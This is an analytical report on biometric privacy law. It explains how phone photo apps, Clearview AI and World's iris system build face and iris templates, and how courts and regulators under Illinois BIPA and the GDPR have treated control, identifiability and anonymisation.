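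### How a phone groups pictures by person

Apple's Photos app sorts pictures of people into a "People album". A detection network draws a box around every face and upper body in each photograph. The software crops the photograph to each box, and two more networks turn the face and torso crops into embeddings. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. Apple*, the main lawsuit over the app, call the face embedding a "faceprint". It has 128 numbers, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). At four bytes a number, the faceprints for a library with 10,000 faces would take up about 5 megabytes, or about as much as a couple of photographs.

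The next step is clustering, which sorts the embeddings into groups that should each contain one person. Apple described its method in an article about iOS 15, the 2021 version of the iPhone's software. Torsos help when somebody has turned away from the camera, but the software compares them only between pictures taken at about the same time and place, because people change clothes. If Ana wears a yellow coat to a party, the coat can link a picture of her face to a picture of her back a minute later. This first pass is strict because the software never separates two pictures once it has joined them.

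A second pass uses faces alone to merge groups from different occasions. It measures the gap between two groups by the median distance between their members, so one bad picture has little effect. Suppose Ana's face in a holiday photograph is at distances of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.9 from her three faces at the party, the last of which is blurred. The median is 0.15 and the average is 0.38, so with a threshold of 0.3, the two groups would merge under the median but not under the average.

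The phone usually does this overnight while it charges. The largest groups become the album, and the user can name each one. When the user takes a new picture, the app compares the face with several typical examples from each group. The app needs no list of names and compares Ana's face only with others in the same library.

In iOS 15 the whole process ran on the phone. Later versions also sync some users' encrypted faceprints through iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

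The people who sued Samsung alleged that its Gallery app groups faces in a similar way, and that it measures the length, width, depth and spacing of features such as the eyes and chin. This is probably no more accurate an account of what a trained network does than the similar description of Tag Suggestions in the Facebook users' complaint.

### The split before 2026

The suit against Apple began in March 2020 as Hazlitt v. Apple and later became Doe v. Apple. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, who also has the Messenger filters case against Meta, has handled it throughout. According to the law firm Hunton, she found in November 2020 that it was too early to say whether BIPA applied, because the parties had not established what data the software collected.

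In 2021 Judge Rosenstengel allowed the claim that Apple possessed the faceprints to proceed. The users had alleged that they could not open or delete the database of faceprints, could not switch the feature off, and had to accept it to use their devices. They also alleged that only Apple could access the data. The judge held that these allegations together amounted to "complete and exclusive control" by Apple. Biometric Update, a trade publication, concluded that a company could possess, in the legal sense, a template stored on somebody else's phone.

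An Illinois appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in Barnett v. Apple (2022), which concerned Touch ID and Face ID, the features that unlock Apple devices by fingerprint or face. The court said that the plaintiffs' theory "equates the product with the company". It reasoned that the device is a tool and its user captures her own biometric data. In Bhavilai v. Microsoft (2024), a federal judge in northern Illinois dismissed a suit over the face-scanning software in Windows for much the same reason. The plaintiff argued that Microsoft designed, licensed and updated the software and controlled people's ability to use it. The judge answered that controlling the software is different from controlling the scans people make with it.

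Barnett and Hazlitt are easier to reconcile than their language suggests. Customers choose to set up Face ID, and the court in Barnett noted that they could turn it off and delete the data. The Apple users in Hazlitt said they had no such choice. Both rulings would have been right under a test based on whether the user had real control over the template.

### G.T. v. Samsung

The plaintiffs in G.T. v. Samsung argued, much as the Apple users had about Photos, that they only licensed the Gallery app, could not alter it and could not turn off the face grouping, but their suit failed. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the trial judge dismissed it because Samsung neither possessed nor collected the data, and because Samsung could not use the data to identify anybody. The Seventh Circuit affirmed on the first ground and assumed, without deciding, that BIPA regulates face templates of this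 kind.

Judge Lee's opinion in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, available on FindLaw, relies on existing Illinois definitions. In a 2005 case about a different statute, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people possess property when they control it or hold it at their disposal. For the verbs in section 15(b), Lee relied on *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), in which the same court said that collect, capture and obtain "all mean to gain control". *Cothron* was a victory for plaintiffs because it exposed employers to damages for every fingerprint scan, but the definition the Seventh Circuit took from it protects manufacturers. The Seventh Circuit held that possessing, collecting, capturing and obtaining biometric data all require the company to have some degree of control over the data, and that supplying the phone and the app is not enough.

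Lee illustrated the rule with a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to project a scene onto paper for tracing. An artist who traces faces and keeps the portraits in a folder has captured information about those faces, but the company that sold the device has no control over the folder.

The comparison works better for who has the portraits than for who decided to make them. An artist chooses each portrait, while the Gallery app, as the plaintiffs described it, makes a template from every face in every saved photograph whether or not the user wants one. Lee answered that Samsung did not force anybody to photograph faces. That is true, but a person who photographs her children is not asking for a database of their templates.

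The plaintiffs also did not allege that the templates were stored anywhere but on their own devices, or that Samsung could "access, modify, or use" them. Because users could once back up their photos to Samsung's cloud servers, the plaintiffs inferred that the templates were uploaded too. Lee thought that this did not follow. The technology supports his view, because a phone can recompute a template from a photograph whenever it needs one and so need not upload both. Samsung's privacy policy said that the company "may collect" biometrics, but this did not show that it had collected these templates.

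Lee conceded that customers cannot easily find out how a company's software works before the company has to hand over evidence, but he said patents and other public documents can reveal a good deal. That reply is the weakest part of the opinion, because a patent seldom shows where a particular phone sends its data. If Rosenstengel had applied the same rule to Hazlitt in 2021, that suit might well have ended before the plaintiffs could add their iCloud claims, which are now their strongest.

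Most BIPA suits begin in the Seventh Circuit's territory or move into its federal courts, so the ruling will affect many of them, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026). The firm advises businesses to create and store templates only on the user's device and to keep no means of reading them. It says that letting users switch the feature off and delete the data reduces the risk further. Storing templates on the device is also more secure, because a thief who breaks into a company's server can take millions of templates at once but has to steal phones one at a time.

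The ruling raises a question about the user's own liability. If the person holding the phone is the one who captures the data, then Ana has captured the face templates of everybody in her photographs. BIPA's duties apply to any "private entity", which the Act defines to include individuals. In Barnett the user had scanned only herself, but Ana has scanned Ben and Dora without giving either of them written notice. People are unlikely to sue a friend over photographs, but Lee's reasoning makes it hard to explain why they couldn't.

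### The classes in Doe v. Apple

On 5 June 2026 Rosenstengel let the Apple users sue as three classes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). The class definitions below come from 9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos’ face recognition*.

| Class | Which Illinois citizens belong to it | Period |
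|---|---|---|
| Local Device Class | Those whose own Apple device put a photograph of them in a People album | Since 13 September 2016 |
| iCloud Subclass | Those with a People album tagged with their own name or another identifier, and with iCloud photo storage switched on | Since 13 September 2016 |
| iCloud Faceprint Subclass | Those with a photograph of themselves in a People album, iOS 17.6 or equivalent software, at least 10 gigabytes of iCloud storage, and 5,000 or more photos and videos in iCloud | Since 25 March 2025 |

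The plaintiffs estimate that the class has up to 6.5 million members, about half the population of Illinois. Beecher Local's *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026) puts possible damages at $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion. The lower figure applies if every violation was negligent, and the higher one if every violation was intentional or reckless.

The classes are large, but they leave out many of the people in the photographs. According to Cult of Mac, the plaintiffs complain that the app makes faceprints even of people who don't own an iPhone. But each class includes only people whose own Apple device sorted a picture of them. If Ana's phone groups twenty pictures of Dora, Dora gains no claim from it, much as Zellmer got nothing from the Facebook settlement.

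*Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reported on 3 August that the Seventh Circuit had refused Apple's request for an immediate appeal against class certification. Four days later, the same court decided G.T. v. Samsung, which gave Apple a better argument than the one in its failed request.

### The September order

Apple asked for summary judgment in September 2025, arguing that the People album does not involve biometrics, that the feature does not "know" who anyone is, and that Apple neither accesses nor controls the album data, according to MLex's *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature* (2025). The plaintiffs asked for a ruling that Apple was liable. On 30 September 2026, Rosenstengel denied their motion and most of Apple's.

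Rijo reports that the parties agree Apple had no written retention policy for this technology and neither notified Illinois users nor obtained their written consent. If the faceprints are biometric data and Apple has them, it has little left to argue on liability.

Judge Rosenstengel took the face crops out of the case against Apple, presumably because a crop is just a smaller photograph and BIPA excludes photographs. She also decertified one class, whose claim rested only on the crops. By elimination, this is the iCloud Subclass, because the other two depend on faceprints.

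### Does encryption remove control?

At a hearing on 27 August, Apple argued that it had never controlled the synced data because end-to-end encryption protected them once they left the phone (Swift, 2026). With this kind of encryption, the user's devices hold the key and the company's server stores only the scrambled version.

A simplified example shows what this encryption hides. Suppose the phone stores Ana's template as the digits 8, 6, 0 and holds a secret key of 5, 9, 3. It adds the two digit by digit and keeps only the last digit of each sum, which gives 3, 5, 3. A server that stores 3, 5, 3 without the key cannot work out the template, because every possible three-digit template has a key that would produce the same result. The server also cannot compare Ana's template with other people's, predict her age or rebuild her face. It can still delete the file, block access to it or move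 it to another data centre.

Rosenstengel held that these remaining powers are enough. In Rijo's summary, Apple controls the data if it can lock, move or delete it, even if Apple cannot read it.

This fits section 15(a) well, because a company can publish a retention schedule and destroy templates on time without reading them. It also fits the Illinois Supreme Court's definition of possession, which includes holding something at one's disposal. Similarly, a storage firm possesses a locked box even if only the customer has the key.

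Apple's best reply on appeal would be that the court in G.T. asked whether Samsung could access, modify or use the data. Apple cannot access or use an encrypted faceprint, and deleting something is an unusual way to modify it. But Lee listed those powers to show that the plaintiffs had alleged none, and did not say that a company needs all of them. His phrase was "some degree" of control, which fits Rosenstengel's reading better, though another panel could easily disagree.

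Encryption may help Apple more on whether the data can identify anybody. In the Messenger case, Rosenstengel agreed that Meta itself had to be able to link the data to a person. If she applies the same rule here, Apple can argue that it cannot identify anybody from encrypted data, whoever controls the file. The plaintiffs would have to answer that the user's own devices can decrypt the data, or that Apple knows whose account the file belongs to. The second answer is weaker, because knowing whose account holds a file does not mean Apple can recognise the faces in it.

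### What a jury would have to decide

One of the three factual disputes Rosenstengel left for trial is whether a faceprint is a scan of face geometry. According to the order, as Rijo reports, the detection network finds landmarks on each face but "does not map the coordinates of the face". The plaintiffs have long wanted to show that the software does more with the landmarks. In an email filed as a court exhibit (*Apple Corporate Witnesses*, 2024), Montroy, a lawyer on their side, called landmarking essential to aligning the face crop. But he was also asking Apple for a witness who knew whether the software on customers' phones used landmarks at all, so the email is better evidence of what the plaintiffs hoped to prove than of how Photos works. Apple's article on iOS 15 mentions landmarks only as a way to draw artificial masks on training photographs. The plaintiffs may not need to rely on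 landmarks, because under the reading of "geometry" that Judge Donato adopted against Facebook, a network can capture the arrangement of a face without explicitly measuring anything.

The second dispute is whether faceprints can identify a person, and the account given by Apple's own engineers weakens the company's position. They described a system that "recognizes people from their visual appearance" and builds a gallery of known individuals, and they trained its face network in much the same way as ArcFace. The gallery would be useless if faceprints could not be used to tell people apart. A faceprint's 128 numbers are enough for this, since FaceNet's embeddings were the same length. Apple is right that the phone has no name for Ana until somebody types it, but a fingerprint scanner also has no name for a print until somebody enters one.

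The hardest point for the plaintiffs to prove is that Apple controls faceprints that never leave the phone. They probably need evidence that Apple can already access the faceprints. They can point out that users cannot uninstall Photos and that Apple writes its software, and Apple could presumably release an update that uploaded every faceprint. But if the power to change the software later counted as control now, Apple would possess every private note and photograph on every iPhone, and the distinction in G.T. between the tool and the data would disappear.

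Most of Apple's potential liability depends on whether it holds the faceprints stored on users' devices. The Local Device Class covers ten years of Apple users, while the remaining iCloud class covers only people with large libraries and recent software since March 2025. If Apple wins on local faceprints and loses on synced ones, it will owe far less than $32.5 billion. *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (Holland, 2026), the latest coverage, reported on 21 October that the judge had largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid having to go to trial or settle.

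### Doorbells and downloadable models

A pending suit concerns Familiar Faces, a feature of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras that recognises people who come to the door. A visitor did not buy the camera and may not know that it recognises faces. Under the Seventh Circuit's test, a court would first have to find out who controls the templates. If Ring keeps them on its servers, it cannot use Samsung's defence, but if only the homeowner can access them, the visitor's complaint is against the homeowner.

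None of these rulings concerned a face recognition network published for anyone to download, so applying the control test to one goes beyond what the judges decided. If a university publishes such a network and a shop downloads it to compute templates of its customers, the university never receives a photograph or a template, cannot delete the shop's file, and may not know that the shop exists. The university's defence is stronger than Samsung's, because Samsung licensed the software on the phone and could update it. The shop plainly controls the templates and owes its customers notice. Biometric Update suggested after Barnett that companies such as FaceTec, whose clients run its algorithms on their own servers, could similarly argue that BIPA does not apply to them.

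This is a sensible result, because the shop can ask its customers for consent and the university can't. But the party that controls a template isn't always the one that can learn something from it. Apple controls the encrypted faceprints on its servers but can't read them. The university doesn't control the shop's templates, but if they leaked, it could match them against photographs, as could anyone who had downloaded the network. Publishing the network therefore makes a stolen template more dangerous, but it doesn't make the university responsible for that template.

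The university's position is weaker for the people in its training photographs, because it had to compute embeddings of their faces on its own computers to train the network. If it used a method like ArcFace's, it also has a reference vector for each person that is very nearly a face template. Apple's engineers describe this vector as the centre of that person's face embeddings. For 100,000 people at 512 numbers each, the reference vectors would take up about 200 megabytes. Developers don't need them after training and can leave them out of the published file. A university that included them would be publishing something close to a template of every person in its training set, and it could not claim that somebody else had made them.

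## Clearview's face vectors and World's iris codes under European data protection law

Apple and Samsung could dispute who held a face template because it was stored on a customer's phone. Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police forces and other government agencies, clearly controls its own templates. Its dispute with European regulators has been about whether their law applies to a company with no office in Europe. World, a project that scans people's irises so that nobody can sign up twice, has a German subsidiary, so it cannot make that argument. It argues instead that it has split up its iris codes so thoroughly that they are no longer personal data.

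### How Clearview makes faces searchable

The First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the first ruling on the company's UK fine, gives the most detailed public account of Clearview's system. Scraping programs copy pictures from public web pages, along with the page's address, any caption and, for social media pictures, the profile's name and a link to it. Clearview discards pictures without faces. For each face in the remaining pictures, its network computes an embedding, which the tribunal calls facial vectors. Clearview stores the embedding close to those of similar faces to make searches efficient.

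In October 2022 Clearview's database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. At 2 kilobytes each, the size of a *City Sentinel* template, vectors for 20 billion faces would take up about 40 terabytes, which would fit on two large hard drives.

A client uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software compares its vectors with the stored ones. It returns up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity, each with a green or amber circle showing how close the match is. The client can open a picture and follow the link to its source page. The software leaves the client to judge whether two pictures show the same person. That judgement matters at this scale, because a network that wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in a billion would still return about 20 wrong pictures in a search of 20 billion.

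The tribunal also found that Clearview's vectors "are not transferable to another system" and that the company does not arrange its database to reveal a person's relatives or ethnicity. The tribunal's evidence on the technology came from Thomas Mulcaire, Clearview's general counsel, who has no IT qualifications. Both findings are accurate but narrow. A phone's face-recognition network cannot use Clearview's vectors directly, but someone who could query both networks could probably fit a map between them. The arrangement of the database also has little bearing on what the vectors contain, since simple classifiers can predict apparent ancestry from the templates of other face networks.

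### What the regulators decided the vectors are

Matthias Marx, a Hamburg resident and member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained after discovering that Clearview had processed his face. In January 2021 the Hamburg data protection authority told Clearview in a letter that it was unlawfully processing the "hash value" of his face (HmbBfDI, 2021). Clearview computes this value by a special mathematical procedure and can use it to identify Marx, so the value is biometric data under Article 4(14) of the GDPR. Article 9 therefore forbids processing it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, which Marx had not given. The authority asked Clearview to delete the value by 12 February.

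The authority used "hash value" to mean the face embedding. The term is slightly unfortunate because Clearview also stores a hash of each picture. That hash is a checksum that changes completely if one pixel changes, so Clearview could not use it to find Marx in another photograph.

The letter was a preliminary finding and covered only that one value, as noyb, the privacy group that had supported Marx, pointed out in *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021). According to noyb's log, the case was still open in 2022. Deleting only the vector achieves little, because a company that keeps the photograph can compute the vector again. Even if Clearview deleted both for Ana, its scrapers would eventually find another picture of her. To keep her out of its database permanently, Clearview would have to compare every new face with hers, which would require keeping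 a template of her face against her wishes.

Country-wide orders are even harder to carry out. In November 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it had (*Decision n° MED 2021-134*, 2021). But Clearview often cannot tell where a person is. After settling with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Illinois in 2022, it blocked pictures whose location data placed them in the state and stopped making vectors of pictures from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". It estimated that only about 2% of its images carried location data.

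The CNIL treated the photographs, their metadata and the information derived from people's faces as personal data, and the templates as biometric data. It made no difference that the photographs were public. The regulator based its order on Article 6, which requires a legal basis for processing any personal data, rather than on Article 9. The only possible basis was the company's legitimate interests, and this failed because people who post a picture don't expect it to be used in a face search engine they have never heard of. Article 6 is the stronger ground because, even if Clearview showed that embeddings are not biometric data, it would still have no legal basis for collecting the photographs and links.

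Clearview did not comply, and the CNIL fined it €20 million in October 2022 and added €5.2 million the following year. By then Italy had also fined it €20 million, finding that it held biometric and geolocation data without an appropriate legal basis (Biometric Update, *Italian privacy authority fines Clearview AI €20M, orders biometrics deletion*). Greece imposed the same fine after Marina Zacharopoulou asked what data Clearview had on her (Biometric Update, *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*). The Dutch regulator announced the largest fine, €30.5 million, in September 2024. The regulator compared the codes to fingerprints and warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview's service would also be illegal.

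The regulators agree that Clearview's face vectors are personal data, but courts have hardly tested this view. Clearview has mainly argued that the regulators have no jurisdiction over it.

### Whether European law reaches Clearview

Under Article 3(2)(b), the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. The UK's version has an equivalent rule. Clearview told the Hamburg authority that it does not watch anyone over time and only offers a snapshot of pictures that are online. The authority disagreed because Clearview's own search report on Marx included an archived stock photograph from 2012, which meant that Clearview was archiving old pages and not just providing a snapshot. The report might well have been inaccurate, but the authority thought that was irrelevant.

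The CNIL's argument was more ambitious. A search gathers a person's pictures and the pages they came from, which may reveal their job, habits and social media accounts, and the CNIL called the result a behavioural profile. It reasoned that posting a picture of oneself is behaviour because it reflects a choice about how much to reveal. A client can also repeat the search later and see what has changed. The argument seems right for a person's own posts but is weaker for a picture that a stranger took and uploaded. Such a picture mainly shows the stranger's online behaviour, though it may still show where the person was and with whom.

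Here are the findings on each question side by side.

| Authority | What the vectors are | Why the law reaches Clearview | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg (2021) | Biometric data, caught by the Article 9 ban | It records people's online activity and keeps it | Preliminary finding, one vector to delete |
| France (2021) | Biometric data, processed with no legal basis | A search result is a behavioural profile | Deletion order, then €20 million |
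| Italy (2022) | Biometric data, processed with no legal basis | The service makes it possible to track people in Italy | €20 million and a deletion order |
| Greece (2022) | Biometric data | Monitoring of people in Greece | €20 million and a deletion order |
| Netherlands (2024) | Biometric data, like fingerprints | Monitoring of people in the Netherlands | €30.5 million |
| UK (2022) | Biometric data, according to the regulator; the tribunals have not ruled | Processing related to clients' monitoring, according to the tribunals | £7.5 million, under appeal |

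The UK case has gone furthest. The First-tier Tribunal ruled only on jurisdiction and left the alleged breaches for later. It held that Clearview's processing fell within the law's territorial scope because it was related to monitoring. But it also held that the law did not apply, because the GDPR excludes activities that fall outside EU law and Clearview's clients were by then all foreign law enforcement and national security bodies or their contractors.

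In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) reversed the second half of that decision. It held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, and does not cover a private company merely because its customers are governments. The judges also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data, with no human watching, so that somebody, possibly another company, can profile people later. A company's processing can also be "related to" monitoring that its clients carry out.

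On this reading, the vectors also matter to the territorial question. Scraped photographs that could not be searched by face would be of little use for profiling anyone. By computing the vectors, Clearview lets a client gather one person's pictures in a single search, which seems to be the database's only purpose.

The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the alleged breaches, but an appeal has delayed that decision. According to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview got permission in December 2025 to go to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 19 to 21 October 2026. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026), a notice from the barristers' chambers that supplied counsel to both sides, describes the appeal as being about the territorial scope of the EU and UK laws.

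Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out Clearview's three grounds as described by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator and so is not a neutral source. To win, Clearview must persuade the court that it does no monitoring itself. It must also show either that its processing isn't related to its clients' monitoring, or that it is exempt because those clients are foreign states. The charity replies that only a state can claim state immunity. Clearview also argues that an order to delete its data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. None of these arguments would settle whether the vectors are biometric data, and if Clearview wins, the UK regulator will be unable to pursue that question.

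### Illinois and the free speech defence

In Illinois, Clearview lost early on the legal status of its face vectors and fought hardest on free speech. The ACLU sued in state court, where Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson held in August 2021 that BIPA covers faceprints made from photographs as well as those made from live people, as JURIST's *Illinois court denies Clearview AI's motion to dismiss privacy lawsuit* (2021) reports. In February 2022, a federal judge also rejected the argument that BIPA excludes faceprints made from photographs, along with the claim that Illinois was regulating conduct outside its borders, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*. Law Street Media notes that Clearview came close to conceding at one hearing that BIPA covers faceprints.

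Clearview's main defence was that making a faceprint is speech. It argued that it gathers public pictures, analyses them and reports which ones seem to show the same person, and that the First Amendment protects gathering and publishing information. *Brief of Amici First Amendment Clinic at Duke Law* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2020) supported the company. Judge Meyerson accepted that faceprinting gets some protection, but she applied intermediate scrutiny, which allows a law that serves an important public interest and restricts speech no more than it needs to, and found that BIPA met this standard. The Act restricts faceprinting because of the risk to the person's privacy, whatever message the company wants to convey, and Clearview may still republish photographs and say who it thinks is in them. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief against Clearview, agreed with her on both points.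 EFF also reports that the federal judge rejected the defence under the same standard.

One difficulty with this reasoning is that BIPA requires written consent, which a company that scrapes billions of strangers' faces has no way of getting. Judge Donato raised a similar concern when he called it "patently unreasonable" to make Facebook write to every non-user in Illinois. Meyerson thought Clearview had caused this problem itself by creating the faceprints without checking whether this was legal.

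No jury has heard the consolidated federal case. The parties agreed a settlement worth 23% of the company, to be paid if Clearview is sold or goes public. Each Illinois class member would get ten shares, those in three other states five, and everyone else one. In July, the Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI* (2026) threw out the settlement's approval because no one-share class member had represented that group when the lawyers divided the money. The opinion describes the vectors as "reflecting the geometry of a person's facial features", but this is background to the dispute over the settlement, like the descriptions in Facebook's appeals.

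### How an iris becomes a code

World launched in July 2023 under the name Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. A user looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs both eyes in infrared light. If the irises do not match any already registered, the user gets a World ID, a credential meant to prove to websites that its owner is a real person with only one such ID. In many countries, users have also received cryptocurrency.

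In the early 1990s, the computer scientist John Daugman devised the method for turning an iris into a code. Software finds the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, and unrolls it into a rectangle, so that the layout is the same whether the pupil is wide or narrow. At many positions on the rectangle, it measures how the texture lines up with small wave patterns and records each result as two bits. The designers choose the wave patterns in advance, so the meaning of each bit is known, unlike the entries in a face template. World's codes have 12,800 bits per eye.

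The software compares two iris codes by the share of bits that differ, called the fractional Hamming distance. Suppose Ana's stored code is 10110010 and a new scan gives 10100110. The fourth and sixth bits differ, so the distance is 2 out of 8, or 0.25. If an eyelash covered the part of the iris behind the sixth bit, the software leaves that bit out and gets 1 out of 7, or 0.14. In case Ana tilted her head, it also shifts one code sideways a few steps at a time and takes the smallest distance.

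Codes from two unrelated irises differ in about half their bits, while two scans of the same eye usually differ in well under a third. With a match threshold of 32%, Daugman put the chance of a false match at about one in 26 million. That is excellent for controlling access to a door, but a uniqueness check compares each new user with everyone already enrolled, so checking one eye against 10 million others would wrongly turn away about a third of new users. World uses longer codes and both eyes to reduce these errors.

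### Splitting the code

World at first stored each iris code whole. In May 2024 it announced that it had deleted the old database and moved to secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs.

For example, four bits of Ana's code might be written as (1, −1, 1, 1), with 1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. The first share is a list of random numbers, say (5, 2, −3, 4). The second share is the code minus the first share, which is (−4, −3, 4, −3), so adding the two shares gives the code back. One organisation stores the first share and another stores the second.

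Now someone's scan at an Orb produces the code (1, −1, −1, 1). The first organisation multiplies it entry by entry with its share and adds up the products, which gives 10. The second does the same and gets −8. The two results add up to 2, the same total they would have got from Ana's real code. With four bits, a total of 2 means that three agree and one differs, so the distance is 0.25. Neither organisation has seen Ana's code.

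The real protocol also splits the newcomer's code, uses arithmetic that makes each share look perfectly random, and reveals only whether the distance is under the threshold, not the distance itself. In the design that World's cryptographers published in 2024, three parties hold the shares, and any two of them could rebuild the codes by combining their shares. Universities and outside companies have since begun holding the shares.

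This is strong template protection. A single share is statistically independent of the iris it came from, so a thief who breaks into one organisation gets only noise and can't train a model to reconstruct the iris. The security depends on the parties not colluding and on nobody breaking into two of them.

### The Bavarian decision

World says that the shares of an iris code are anonymous, because no holder has anything that relates to a person and nobody stores the code itself. If so, the GDPR doesn't apply to the shares, and users have no right to have them deleted.

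If Ana could have her code deleted, she could go back to an Orb and get a second World ID. The credential would then no longer show that its owner has only one, and showing this is central to the project. The company therefore needs either an exception to the right to erasure or data that the right does not cover.

Because Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary is in Erlangen, the Bavarian data protection authority (BayLDA) became the company's lead regulator in the EU. Before the BayLDA reached a decision, Spain ordered a temporary stop to iris scanning in March 2024, and a Spanish court declined to lift the order. Portugal ordered a similar stop later that month after complaints that minors had been scanned.

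The BayLDA announced its decision on 19 December 2024. It gave World one month from the decision taking effect to set up a deletion procedure that complies with the GDPR. It also ordered World to obtain explicit consent for certain steps in future and to delete some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. The authority's president, Michael Will, said that everybody who had given their iris data would be able to enforce their right to erasure. World appealed, saying it wanted the courts to decide whether technology like its own meets the EU's definition of anonymisation.

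Courts and regulators outside Europe have mostly objected to how World gets consent, which is easier to challenge than its cryptography. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, partly because it had induced people to consent by offering them cryptocurrency. That November, Thailand's regulator ordered the deletion of about 1.2 million people's iris data.

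### Identifiable by whom?

World's appeal depends on an old uncertainty in European law. Data is personal if it relates to an "identifiable" person, but the definition doesn't say who must be able to identify them. Almost no data would be anonymous if it were enough for anyone at all to be able to do so, but if only the holder's ability counted, a company could escape the law by giving the key that links the data to people to someone it trusts.

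The EU Court of Justice took a middle position in 2016 in Breyer, a case about a German politician's IP address. The website operator could not tell who was behind the address, but the internet provider could. The court said the address could be personal data even if the operator did not hold all the identifying information, as long as it had a realistic and lawful way to get the rest. It could do so through the authorities if somebody attacked the site.

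EDPS v SRB, decided on 4 September 2025, is the fullest statement so far. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, had it sold, and then asked the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with random codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list linking codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, agreed, but the EU's General Court sided with the SRB in 2023.

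The Court of Justice overturned that ruling, though it agreed with the SRB that coded data is not personal for everybody just because somebody has the key. If the recipient cannot undo the coding, including by checking the data against other sources, the data may not be personal in its hands. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the agency collects it, and at that moment the SRB knew who everyone was. It should therefore have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court also repeated an earlier point that if a holder makes data available to somebody who can identify the people, the data is personal for that recipient and, indirectly, for the holder.

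The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the definition of personal data is the same as in the GDPR. Under its reasoning, whether a split iris code is personal data depends on who holds it.

| Holder | What it has | Can it pick somebody out? | Probable status |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, while the Orb scans | Pictures of the eyes and the whole code | Yes | Personal and biometric data |
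| One share holder alone | Numbers that look random | No | Arguably not personal |
| The share holders together | The power to test any new code against every stored one | Yes | Probably personal |
| World, after the split | Whatever control it has over the holders and the check | Depends on that control | The crux of the dispute |

In the first row, World already has most of the GDPR's duties. When the Orb photographs Ana's eyes, World has an image of her irises, which it collects to distinguish her from everyone else. This is processing for unique identification under Article 9, so World needs her explicit consent or another exception. Splitting the code a second later doesn't remove these duties, just as the SRB was not excused from its own because Deloitte could not identify the people concerned.

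A party holding only one share has the best case for anonymity in this report so far. It cannot identify Ana even with a camera and the right software, whereas Facebook could have done so with the signatures it deleted. It is still unclear whether the party could realistically get a second share. A contractual promise not to pool shares isn't enough under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines. A technical barrier or a law against pooling would help more.

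It is difficult to accept that the system as a whole is anonymous, because its purpose is to detect when Ana comes back. The holders never learn her name or see her code, but after their calculation the Orb turns her away and lets Ben in. Refusing somebody a second ID singles them out for different treatment, which the Board's guidelines count as identification. World can fairly reply that its network recognises only people who walk up to an Orb, and that it cannot search for someone in a crowd or link them to anything else. That is a good reason to think World's design much less dangerous than Clearview's, but it seems to bear much more on how serious the interference is than on whether the shares taken together relate to a person.

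The appeal will probably depend on whether the court considers each share separately or the system as a whole. World's cryptography supports a good defense if the court considers each share, but none if it considers the whole system, because a uniqueness check has to single people out to work.

Clearview gets nothing from the relative approach. It holds the vectors, the network, the photographs and the links to the pages they came from.

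### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed writing its own version of the relative approach into the GDPR. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that organisation merely because someone else, including a possible later recipient, could identify the person. The Commission would also get the power to specify when coded data stops being personal for certain holders.

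The Commission presented this as putting the SRB ruling into the statute. The argument for it is that hospitals, researchers and companies routinely exchange coded data, and that it's wasteful to apply the whole GDPR to a recipient who cannot find out whose data it is. Critics answered that the text goes further than the court did. The Board and the EDPS urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to adopt it because it would considerably narrow the concept of personal data. noyb also campaigned against it.

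The critics are right about at least one sentence of the Commission's text. Suppose a laboratory has a file of face templates but not the network that made them, and gives the file to a company that has the network. Under the court's case law, the file is personal data for the company and, indirectly, for the laboratory. Under the Commission's wording, the laboratory could argue that a later recipient's ability to identify people doesn't make the file personal data for the laboratory. Each party holding a share of World's iris codes could likewise argue that it cannot identify anybody itself, and disregard what the others could do with its share.

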